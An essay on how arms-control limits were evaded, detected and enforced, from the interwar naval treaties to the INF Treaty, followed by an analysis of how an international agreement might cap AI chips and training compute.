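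The record is still incomplete. Zilinskas explains that Biopreparat's staff, including its managers, lacked the clearance to know about the highest-level decisions. The Soviet documents remain secret, outsiders still cannot enter the military institutes, and none of the officers who ran the military side of the programme has spoken about it except to deny it. He therefore considers a revived programme possible, which is a reasonable worry but not evidence that one exists.

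The earlier Soviet programme, which began around 1928, came to light in a similar way. Western intelligence knew very little about it between the wars. German officers learned much more after 1941 by questioning Soviet prisoners who had worked at military sites, although some of the prisoners' information was wrong.

### Preparing to break a limit

A state can shorten its breakout time without making the limited item, by finishing designs, ordering tools, storing parts and training people. In the earlier example, a battleship took three years to build, and the builder's rivals could respond with six months to spare. If the builder already has the guns and armour and needs only two years, the rivals respond six months too late, even though they notice the keel just as quickly.

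Slow production warns rivals only if they can see the slow stages. The British Admiralty worried about missing them even before there were any naval treaties. From late 1908 it received reports that Germany was collecting materials for battleships in advance and building some of the ships in secret, which might let the German fleet overtake the British before Britain could react. The reports helped set off a public panic.

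Germany later did something similar with submarines. Its navy smuggled frames and parts into the naval base at Kiel, and by 1934 it had 12 boats ready for assembly, according to Koch and colleagues. This was more than preparation, because bringing in the parts broke the ban on importing weapons, but an observer who counted submarines at Kiel would have found none.

The navy was more careful when it tested weapons on its small torpedo boats. Admiral Raeder testified at Nuremberg that in 1932 he had the boats armed one at a time, with the weapons removed after each test, so that there was never more than one armed boat (Nuremberg Trials Project). He told interrogators that the navy had tried to fulfil the letter of the treaty while still making progress (PHDN). As a defendant he had good reason to describe it this way, but the method does fit that aim, because the navy learned how to arm the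 whole group while an inspector would have found at most one armed boat.

People were harder to limit than equipment. The Allies made German soldiers serve for twelve years and officers for twenty-five, to stop the army from building up a reserve by putting large numbers of men through short training. The army used the rule to turn its 100,000 men into a highly trained core for a much larger force. When Hitler renounced the arms limits in March 1935, he announced an army of 500,000.

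A government could also fund evasion in secret. After 1933 the German navy had a secret budget besides its public one, and Schuessler records that the government greatly enlarged the secret budget with funds meant for creating jobs. A foreign analyst who read only the published naval estimates would have missed this money.

Japan may have prepared its *Mogami* class cruisers for larger guns. The ships first carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, as the London treaty required of light cruisers. Japan later left the treaties and, from 1939, replaced these guns with 8-inch ones. According to a reader's comment on Naval Gazing, the turret rings had been the right size for 8-inch mountings from the start. A comment is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because Japan exchanged the turrets quickly across the whole class.

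A Soviet decree of 1958 led to civilian microbiology plants that could switch to making biological weapons in wartime, according to the encyclopaedia article *Biopreparat*. In peacetime, such a plant might contain nothing illegal.

Preparation is difficult to judge because most of it has an innocent explanation. Airlines need pilots, and any army wants experienced officers. Stocks with no civilian use are better evidence, and the frames at Kiel would have been hard to explain if the Allies had found them. Another sign can be that a country is paying to keep people and factories that its permitted forces do not need.

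A country that prepares in secret can rearm faster, but it still has to produce the weapons. Krupp had prototype tanks in the 1920s, yet it was due to deliver only 100 tanks by March 1934 and another 650 a year later. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, they were still short of men and equipment, and Hitler depended on bluff. Secret work had given Germany a head start, but its rivals still had time to act.

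### Whether visible production made the difference

| Evasion | How far over the limit | What rivals knew, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight warships | From 17 to about 31 per cent per ship | They knew of the ships almost at once but were unsure of their weight for years |
| German submarines | Parts for 12 boats, when Germany was allowed none | Work began in about 1920, and Germany dropped its camouflage in 1935 |
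| Soviet biological weapons | A whole programme, when the convention allowed none | They had strong suspicions from 1979, but confirmation came in 1989, about 17 years after the programme began |

Visible production kept governments' cheating small, because it was hard to lie much about a battleship that others could see in the shipyard. It did not prevent cheating or expose it quickly. An error in the weight of *Littorio*, for example, lasted for more than eight years.

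Germany offers the fairest comparison between submarines and battleships because it cheated on the limits for both in the 1930s. It could store the parts for a dozen complete submarines, but could add only about a fifth to a battleship's weight before foreign designers became suspicious. The comparison is imperfect because Versailles banned submarines completely, so any German submarine had to be secret, while the 1935 agreement allowed battleships and gave Germany less to hide.

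Technical evidence was most useful for the ships, because designers could check a declared weight against a hull they had seen. For the hidden programmes, rivals depended much more on people such as Pasechnik and Scheidemann. Governments can't count on defectors, and the Soviet programme ran for 17 years before a senior one arrived.

The known cases probably make evasion look easier to uncover than it is. Historians can describe Germany's methods in detail because the Allies captured its records, and the Soviet programme because the Soviet state was collapsing. If a government cheated but neither lost a war nor collapsed, its cheating may still be secret.

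## Judging a violation and responding to it

In January 1961, while negotiators argued about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after detection. He warned that a government may cheat even if it expects to be caught, as long as it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" its rivals' reaction. Roberts (2001) points out in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* that people tend to remember the question as rhetorical, although Iklé tried to answer it.

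### What a cheating state stands to lose

A year earlier, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had discussed four possible consequences of a detected violation:

- a reaction from world opinion
- a political reaction from the injured country
- military measures that restore the situation to what it would have been without the agreement
- measures that go beyond restoration

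He thought little of world opinion because people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. Sanctions would also be hard to keep up, because the injured country might not want to jeopardise its other long-term policies.

Iklé thought that restoring the balance was a weak deterrent because it only takes away what the cheat has gained. He described the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Put as arithmetic:

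expected gain from cheating = (1 − p)G − pL

Here p is the chance of detection, G is the gain from cheating unnoticed, and L is the loss from punishment. Suppose G is 10 and p is 0.9. If the rivals only restore the balance, L is zero and the cheat still expects to gain 1. The cheat expects a net loss once L exceeds about 1.1. If p is only 0.5, that threshold rises to 10.

This reasoning assumes that the cheating state gets nothing from the agreement itself. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that loses the deal also loses its reward for complying, so ending the deal is already a punishment. It hurts a state severely if that state values the limit, but hardly at all if it wants to be free of it.

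Punishment also harms the country that imposes it. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", because that country has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. A government has less reason to comply if it doubts that its rivals will make these sacrifices.

### From evidence to a response

A government has to judge its evidence before it responds, and it usually has to persuade other governments too. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Some of these allies concluded they could not trust American evidence. Roberts also suspects that governments sometimes dispute the evidence because accepting it would oblige them to act.

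A breach can be certain and still matter little. The Reagan administration argued that small violations become precedents for larger ones if nobody objects. That is a good reason to protest small violations, but not to treat every breach alike, since few treaties would survive if a breach as minor as an overweight cruiser could end them. The parties to a treaty with many members may also disagree about who is in danger. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

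A government that accuses another country of a violation has to decide how much evidence to publish. Details may show the violator how its rivals found out, which helps it hide the next violation. Without details, other countries have to take the accusation on trust.

Governments have tried at least six kinds of response. Most of these examples come from the study of violations by Koch and colleagues.

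| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | American complaints about a Soviet radar, 1983–89 | The Soviet Union dismantled it |
| Renegotiation | British and French offer of equal force limits to Germany, 1935 | Hitler did not respond |
| Matching | Higher American, British and French limits on battleships, 1938 | Japan went on building larger ones |
| Sanctions | UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 | North Korea went on testing missiles and nuclear weapons |
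| Withdrawal | American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, 2019 | The treaty ended |
| Force | American and British strikes on Iraq, 1998 | Iraq cooperated less |

Threats of force sometimes worked better than force, but only while the other side believed them. Germany complied more in the 1920s when Britain and France together threatened to occupy its territory or prolong an existing occupation. Iraq became somewhat more open to inspectors in November 2002, when an invasion looked likely, though the United States and Britain went on to invade.

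### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty of 1972 was meant to stop either superpower from defending its whole territory against missiles. Such a defence needs interceptors, which a state could make and store in secret, and large radars to track incoming warheads. Koch and colleagues explain that such a radar took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build and was impossible to hide from satellites. The negotiators therefore relied on radar construction for warning that a state was building such a defence. They allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors.

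In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was eventually about 270 feet tall and 500 feet long. Work had probably begun in 1981 or 1982, so the United States took a year or more to notice it, perhaps because analysts had no reason to search that region closely. Analysts can miss even a huge building if they don't look in the right place, but this one was built slowly enough to leave years to respond.

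The treaty did not restrict radars for tracking objects in space. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve such radars, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviets had refused both. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but this explanation was weak because the radar pointed towards the horizon instead of upwards and was bigger than it needed to be for that purpose. Soviet officials knew this, and in an internal note, Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inland.

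Moscow seems to have chosen Krasnoyarsk to save money. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), cites two former Soviet experts who said a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have been extremely difficult to build on. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred Krasnoyarsk. According to Koch and colleagues, former officials say Moscow expected the United States to find the radar but accept it as a technical violation.

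Americans disagreed more about the importance of the breach than about whether it had occurred. In 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar was mainly for early warning and closed the last gap in Soviet coverage. Pentagon officials thought the site was ideal for directing a missile defence. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 found the radar unsuited to that, and argued that it was not yet a violation because it was so far from finished. The CIA was probably right about the radar's purpose, since its view matches later Soviet accounts. But allowing the radar because it was unfinished would have defeated the purpose of the rule, which gave warning only if the United States could object before the radar worked.

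For six years the Soviet Union offered less than the Americans wanted. Complaints in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for compliance questions, did not resolve the dispute because neither delegation had authority to change its government's position. From 1985, ministers and then presidents took up the matter. The Soviets offered to stop work if the United States did the same at its radars in Greenland and Britain, which they called illegal. The Americans replied that they were only modernising radars that the treaty had allowed to stay.

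In November 1987, six senior Soviet officials set out their fallback positions in a memo, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, later published by George Washington University. As a last resort, they would remove the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports that the Soviet diplomat Viktor Karpov admitted at a private lunch in August 1988 that the radar was in the wrong place. A week later, a meeting in Geneva broke up because the Soviets still refused to dismantle it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in September the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still proposing to turn the site into an international space centre.

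The United States insisted on complete dismantlement but threatened few penalties. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, which the Senate had never approved, partly because of Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he called compliance with old agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty that December. The Pentagon wanted to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the ABM Treaty, but the State Department objected and Reagan never declared one. At Geneva, though, his officials said further nuclear agreements were impossible until the radar was gone.

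In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth. This is hard to believe, since he was one of the six officials who signed the 1987 memo. Dismantling began only in about May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

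Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and the rest to Gorbachev. Neither explains the timing alone, because the American demand hardly changed between 1983 and 1989, and Gorbachev tried to keep the radar for more than four years after he took power. He most likely gave up the radar because he wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which became START I, and the Americans kept telling him that the radar was blocking it.

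### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001. Russia probably began to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence described how Russia disguised the missile's tests.

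The treaty allowed a party to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the party meant to deploy it on ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

American officials suspected a violation by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). To explain the delay, the Federation of American Scientists suggested in *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* that analysts had disagreed about the missile's range, or that the early test flights had been too short to break the limit. The 2018 account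 of the tests suggests that analysts faced another difficulty in having to establish that Russia had fired the same missile from both launchers.

At first the United States published neither the missile's name nor its evidence of the violation. Russia denied the violation and demanded more information, which American officials saw as an attempt to learn how they had detected it. The officials gave Russia the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after the United States published its name, 9M729, in late 2017, and then maintained that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. The United States may have kept the name secret for too long, since publishing it ended one denial even though it did not settle the dispute.

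Talks in the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017 made no progress. The Obama administration considered economic and military responses but took none publicly. Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign attachés and journalists, but this gave them no evidence of how far the missile had flown. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended six months later. Russia has since used the missile against Ukraine, according to the EurAsian Times' *Decoding 9M729, The Missile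 That Killed INF Treaty*.

Koch and colleagues use the case to argue that the inspections should have lasted longer. They are right that ten years after the last missiles were gone was too short, but the old inspections might not have caught the 9M729, because they covered only one factory gate and sites already linked to the treaty's missiles. American intelligence found the missile without inspections. They would probably have been more useful after that, by giving both governments an accepted way to examine the disputed missile and its launcher.

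Better evidence might not have changed Russia's decision. American intelligence judged that Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty so it could threaten targets across Europe. Krepon suggests that Russian generals wanted back the missiles Gorbachev had given up, though he calls this speculative. Washington had nothing to offer in 2019 that Moscow seemed to want more than the missile, whereas in 1989 Moscow had wanted another agreement more than it wanted the radar.

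### The escalator clause and the end of the naval treaties

Britain, the United States and France signed the last of the naval treaties in London in March 1936. Japan was already leaving the system, so the treaty had to work with a major navy outside it. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, set no total tonnage for any fleet. It kept the 35,000-ton cap on battleships, lowered the limit on their guns from 16 inches to 14, and banned building heavy cruisers until 1943 unless another country's cruisers threatened a party's security.

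The treaty also gave the parties warning of one another's plans before construction began, as long as they reported honestly. Each government had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year. At least four months before it laid a ship's keel, it had to send them the ship's displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed and guns. If it made an important change to those particulars before laying the keel, it had to report the change and wait another four months.

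The 14-inch gun limit depended on Japan. If any power that had signed the Washington treaty failed to accept the new limit by 1 April 1937, it would return to 16 inches. Before the deadline, the British told the United States that they would ask Japan to accept 14 inches and to do nothing that might bring "the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to Hull, the American secretary of state, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. The United States left Britain to make the request alone.

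Japan had little interest in making such a promise. Grew had reported in December 1936 that the navy minister intended to keep construction secret, because publishing the plans would endanger Japan and drag it into a naval race. Grew added that an unpopular government could not appear to give way to foreigners over its navy. Japan did not accept the lower limit, so the limit went back to 16 inches.

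An escalator clause dealt with ships that broke the limits on size or guns. It worked in four steps:

1. A country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits.
2. A party that thought its security required a response told the others exactly which limits it meant to exceed, and why.
3. The parties consulted to keep the departure as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, each party could exceed the limits, subject to anything they had agreed in the meantime.

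By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Britain asked Japan to assure it that they were false, and Japan refused. In a note published on 1 April, the British government said it therefore had "no alternative" but to regard the reports as substantially correct, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from that month. Japanese naval circles explained that a weaker navy needs secrecy.

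This was a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence. The British did not have to prove what was behind the screens in Japanese shipyards or reveal what their spies knew, because Japan could have answered the question. The approach puts an honest but secretive state at a disadvantage, but the only penalty was that other navies could build bigger ships.

In the consultations, Britain wanted to go no higher than 42,500 tons, while the Americans wanted larger ships. They settled on 45,000 tons in June. France said it would stay at 35,000 unless another European power went higher.

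The clause let the three countries respond together without ending their treaty. This was restoration in Iklé's sense, but it could not hurt Japan, which no longer wanted anything from the treaty that the others could take away. Even the new limit was far below the true size of *Yamato*. Japanese naval circles also used the decision to raise the limit to argue that Japan would have to build bigger ships, although it had laid down *Yamato* the year before.

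The treaty was due to run until the end of 1942, and Britain was supposed to begin consultations on a successor in late 1940. But a party at war could suspend its obligations, and Britain and France went to war in September 1939.

Japan left the naval system openly, and its rivals knew that it was building very large ships, so poor detection did not end the system. Hitler publicly renounced the Versailles limits in 1935, and Britain and France did little beyond protesting and offering him a new treaty. More accurate figures for the weight of foreign ships would have helped designers, but they would not have given Japan a reason to return or made Britain and France more willing to confront Germany. Detection did fail in the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

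### What four violations can show

Koch and colleagues wrote their study partly to answer Iklé. They asked the same twelve questions about German rearmament, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea, and found that only the radar violation ended without war and with the violator back in compliance.

North Korea was the worst failure. It joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed the inspections the treaty required. In 1994 it promised the United States it would comply in return for economic and energy aid. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the Americans learned of a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. More promises, aid and sanctions followed, but in 2009 it declared that no agreement bound it any longer. China would not enforce sanctions strictly because it feared the North Korean regime would collapse.

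Koch and colleagues conclude that unequal stakes may matter most. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il thought their survival was at stake, and Germany wanted to be a great power again. The countries enforcing the limits had other concerns. Britain and France were tired of supervising Germany by 1927, and Russia, China and France later wanted normal relations with Iraq. The stakes were about equal in the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the Americans held out longer.

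The finding is plausible, but stakes are hard to measure independently of the result. Saying that American resolve outlasted Soviet resolve is close to just saying that the Soviets gave in. The study also suggests that limits between two countries are easier to enforce than limits among many, but Krasnoyarsk is its only purely bilateral case.

A larger problem is that all four cases involve cheating. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that critics might call this a skewed sample, but reply that agreements nobody violated are rare. Even a treaty with one violator, however, may have many members that comply, and a study of violators cannot show how many of those compliant members would have cheated if they had not feared a response. The conclusion that it may be "nearly impossible" to deter a determined violator therefore goes further than the evidence. Koch and colleagues also found that fear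 of detection had some effect on Germany and Iraq.

The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), a book from the same institute, draws a much broader sceptical lesson, arguing that for a century the United States has repeatedly fared worse than its partners because it expects them to keep their word.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that a treaty can survive cheating. The ABM Treaty outlasted the Krasnoyarsk dispute, and Washington and Moscow negotiated the INF Treaty while that dispute was unresolved. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other countries to use them, and North Korea's departure from the NPT did not start a rush for nuclear weapons. They add that a treaty may provide useful information after a violation. Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty helped the United States respond to Russia's actions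 in Ukraine in 2014, despite earlier doubts about Russian compliance.

These cases show that one violation need not destroy a limit. They are weaker evidence for reciprocity, the idea that each side complies because the other would otherwise stop, because few countries may have wanted chemical weapons, whatever Syria did. The SALT II limits are a counterexample. From 1982 the United States promised to observe them as long as the Soviet Union did, and Koch and colleagues say the Soviets agreed but did not comply.

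The best evidence for reciprocity comes from Krasnoyarsk. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to a strategic arms agreement. He was justifying an unpopular decision, but the argument makes sense only if his government valued American restraint. Reciprocity probably works when both sides still want the limit, as they did then. It gave the other parties little influence over Japan in 1938 or Russia in 2019.

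### Terms that make a limit last

These cases suggest several terms to negotiate while relations are still good. The most obvious is that **inspections should last as long as the limit**. Koch and colleagues warn governments not to weaken verification because relations have improved, since relations can worsen. A permanent right to a few visits may be more useful than intensive inspections that expire, because a government that has started to cheat is unlikely to agree to new inspections.

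Exemptions need their own checks because a country can disguise a violation as exempt activity. The Soviets passed off the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-tracking radar, a type that was legal, and Russia passed off tests of the 9M729 as tests of a missile for ships or aircraft. A requirement to give advance notice of exempt radars and tests would have forced each country to explain itself earlier or break another rule, though it would not have prevented either violation.

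A review works best if it has a fixed date and involves people who can make decisions. The ABM Treaty had a commission and a review every five years, but the radar dispute progressed only when ministers and presidents took it up. The 1936 treaty scheduled its main review more than four years after signature, which was too late for the naval race already beginning.

The right notice period for leaving depends on how quickly a state can build the limited item. It should satisfy:

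notice + time to build > time to respond

In the earlier examples, a battleship took three years to build and rivals needed two to respond, so they would be safe even without notice. A factory could switch to bombers in two months, but rivals needed six to respond, so the treaty would have to require more than four months' notice. A notice period protects rivals only if the other state waits for it to end before building, and Russia had already deployed its missile when the INF Treaty's six-month notice period began.

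A response short of withdrawal also helps. The escalator clause allowed the parties to raise one limit and keep the rest. The "snapback" procedure in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could restore sanctions without any party leaving, and Iran could have them lifted again by correcting the violation. Such a procedure still depends on governments being willing to use it.

Governments can also plan their responses before anyone cheats. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, it thought an illegal early-warning radar was very unlikely because detection seemed almost certain. When one appeared, it had no response ready. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered a permanent "Red Team" to work out how the Soviets might evade agreements. Koch and colleagues recommend setting up a similar team before negotiations start. They also advise a government to make clear in advance that it will respond, but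 to threaten only what it is willing to carry out.

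## Setting a limit on AI chips and computing power

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that a military AI system will probably look like a civilian one, with any sign of its purpose hidden in its code, so inspectors would need to examine its internal workings. But because armed forces and businesses are building AI into so many other things, inspectors could also learn about weapons and products outside the agreement, which few states would allow. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

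One response is to limit the hardware instead of the software. Developers train their most capable AI models on thousands of AI chips, specialised processors that very few companies can make. Vaynman and Volpe left semiconductors out of their study, so their historical evidence does not cover this option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and kept AI chips in monitored data centres. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task.

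A ban on all training above a certain size applies to military and civilian AI alike, so no one has to tell them apart. But it also restricts civilian industry, whereas the naval treaties did not limit how many liners shipyards could build. Inspectors in a data centre could also still learn secrets.

### Why chips are easier to count than models

An AI chip has three main parts or stages, and very few companies can supply any of them:

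1. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic, the part that calculates. It prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.
2. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that holds data and feeds it to the logic.
3. TSMC joins the logic and memory in a process called advanced packaging.

Memory and packaging plants are better places to count AI chips than logic factories. The research group Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic goes into other products, such as phones.

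Chips are too small to see from a satellite, but their production can be observed, mainly because so few plants can make them. In this respect chips resemble fissile material more than battleships. Barnett (2026) judges in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI study, that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, so a limit would start with far more items to track than the 70 capital ships that the Washington negotiators of 1922 could list by name.

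Models are much harder to count than chips. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the largest openly available ones take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett points out that nobody knows how a state could prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. A limit on hardware therefore has to take effect before the model is trained.

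Counting chips does not show how they are used. The same chip can run software for answering customers' questions, searching for new drugs or selecting military targets, and an army could run a powerful model on a tiny share of its country's chips. States accepted close checks on uranium and plutonium partly because those materials have few uses, while AI chips have many. A cap on chips would therefore be a poor way to ban military AI, but it is better suited to limiting how powerful a model anyone can train.

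### Five possible units

Negotiators would still have to choose what to measure, as they did when they chose tonnage for ships.

| Unit | What it catches | What escapes it | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Large stocks, whatever their use | A capable model running on a few chips | Chip makers from sales records, inspectors by counting |
| Computing capacity of a site | Large data centres | One training run split between several sites | Outsiders roughly, from buildings and power use; inspectors more exactly |
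| Operations in one training run | Very large new models | Better methods, and heavy use of a model after training | The developer; others need its records or access to its chips |
| Links between chips | Chips wired together for training | Methods that need little communication | Inspectors with access to the cables |
| Model capabilities | Dangerous abilities, however the developer produced them | Abilities that tests miss, and undeclared models | Testers with access to the model |

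**Chips held** is the simplest unit, but a plain count would soon mean little because chips keep getting more powerful. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, the H100, cost six times as much as its leading chip of 2016 and did 17 times as much computation per dollar, which makes it about 100 times as powerful. Scher and colleagues therefore count in H100-equivalents, and their draft would allow no more than 16 of these together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

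A treaty would also have to define which processors count as AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce such agreements, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and says that whether these could be used to break a limit needs more research. A performance threshold would encourage manufacturers to sell chips just below it, much as navies built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton treaty limit.

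**The capacity of a site**, measured in operations per second, shows what the owner could do there but not what the owner is doing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could train 23 models a month the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The same site could instead train one much larger model or answer queries from millions of users.

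**Operations in one training run** is the unit that most laws and treaty drafts use. For a language model, a standard approximation is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Volunteers trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², operations.

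The formula is simple, but defining what it counts would take as much care as defining standard displacement did. Negotiators would have to decide whether to include failed runs, later training of the same model, and the computation used to generate training data with another model. They would also need a rule for numerical precision, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less exact numbers.

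**Links between chips** matter because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large volumes of corrections to it, while chips that answer users send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference to limit training. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to anything outside the group. Inspectors could check the links without reading any code, which would protect the owner's secrets. The weakness is that developers are learning to train models over slow links.

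**Model capabilities** are closest to what governments worry about. But Barnett notes that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often miss important abilities and that their scores are hard to translate into a level of risk. Testing also comes late, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability already has the model and probably several copies. Scher and Thiergart describe the size of a training run as only sometimes a useful proxy for risk, but a developer knows the size before training begins.

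### Thresholds in laws and treaty drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four proposals from 2025. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues. For the laws, the figures come from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

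| Law or proposal | Operations that trigger duties | Operations above which training is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵: safety evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave | No ban |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶: publication of safety information and reports of incidents | No ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²²: approval and monitoring | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10²⁵ |
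| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵: licence | 10²⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵: licence | 10²⁷ |

The strictest ban sets a limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and training GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. A ban at 10²⁴ would stop anyone from training even GPT-4 again, while one at 10²⁷ would allow a run 15 times the size of GPT-5's. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low limit because nobody knows what size of run produces dangerous abilities. The negotiators of 1922 had an easier task because they knew what a 35,000-ton battleship could do.

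Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a site. *A Narrow Path* would ban sites faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly the speed of 10,000 H100s. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take just over three years at that speed. *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit ten times higher, which would allow the same run in about four months. Real runs take longer, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A cap on speed and a cap on a run's total operations are harder to get around together than either is alone, as with the naval rules that capped both the size of a battleship and a fleet's total tonnage.

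The two laws are not arms limits, but they show what governments have been willing to accept. Both let companies train models of any size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. A rival state would want much stronger verification than self-reporting.

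### How a fixed cap loses force

Better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after t years a cap of C operations allows what once took:

C × gᵗ

With g at 3, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow, after two years, a model that used to take 9 × 10²⁴.

Estimates of g vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 when training data and model size stay the same. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high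 estimate, which measures how quickly later developers match what somebody has already achieved.

| g | Growth in what a fixed cap allows after two years | Time until a cap of 10²⁴ allows a model as able as GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.6 times | 8.9 years |
| 2.7 | 7 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 100 times | 1.8 years |
| 60 | 3,600 times | 1 year |

The low estimates are incomplete. Gundlach's excludes better data, and the estimate of 2.7 covers only the first and largest stage of training, although developers now do much of their work in later stages. Ho's figure includes better data and the later stages, but he describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". A negotiator would be wise to plan for a g of at least 3 and be ready for 10.

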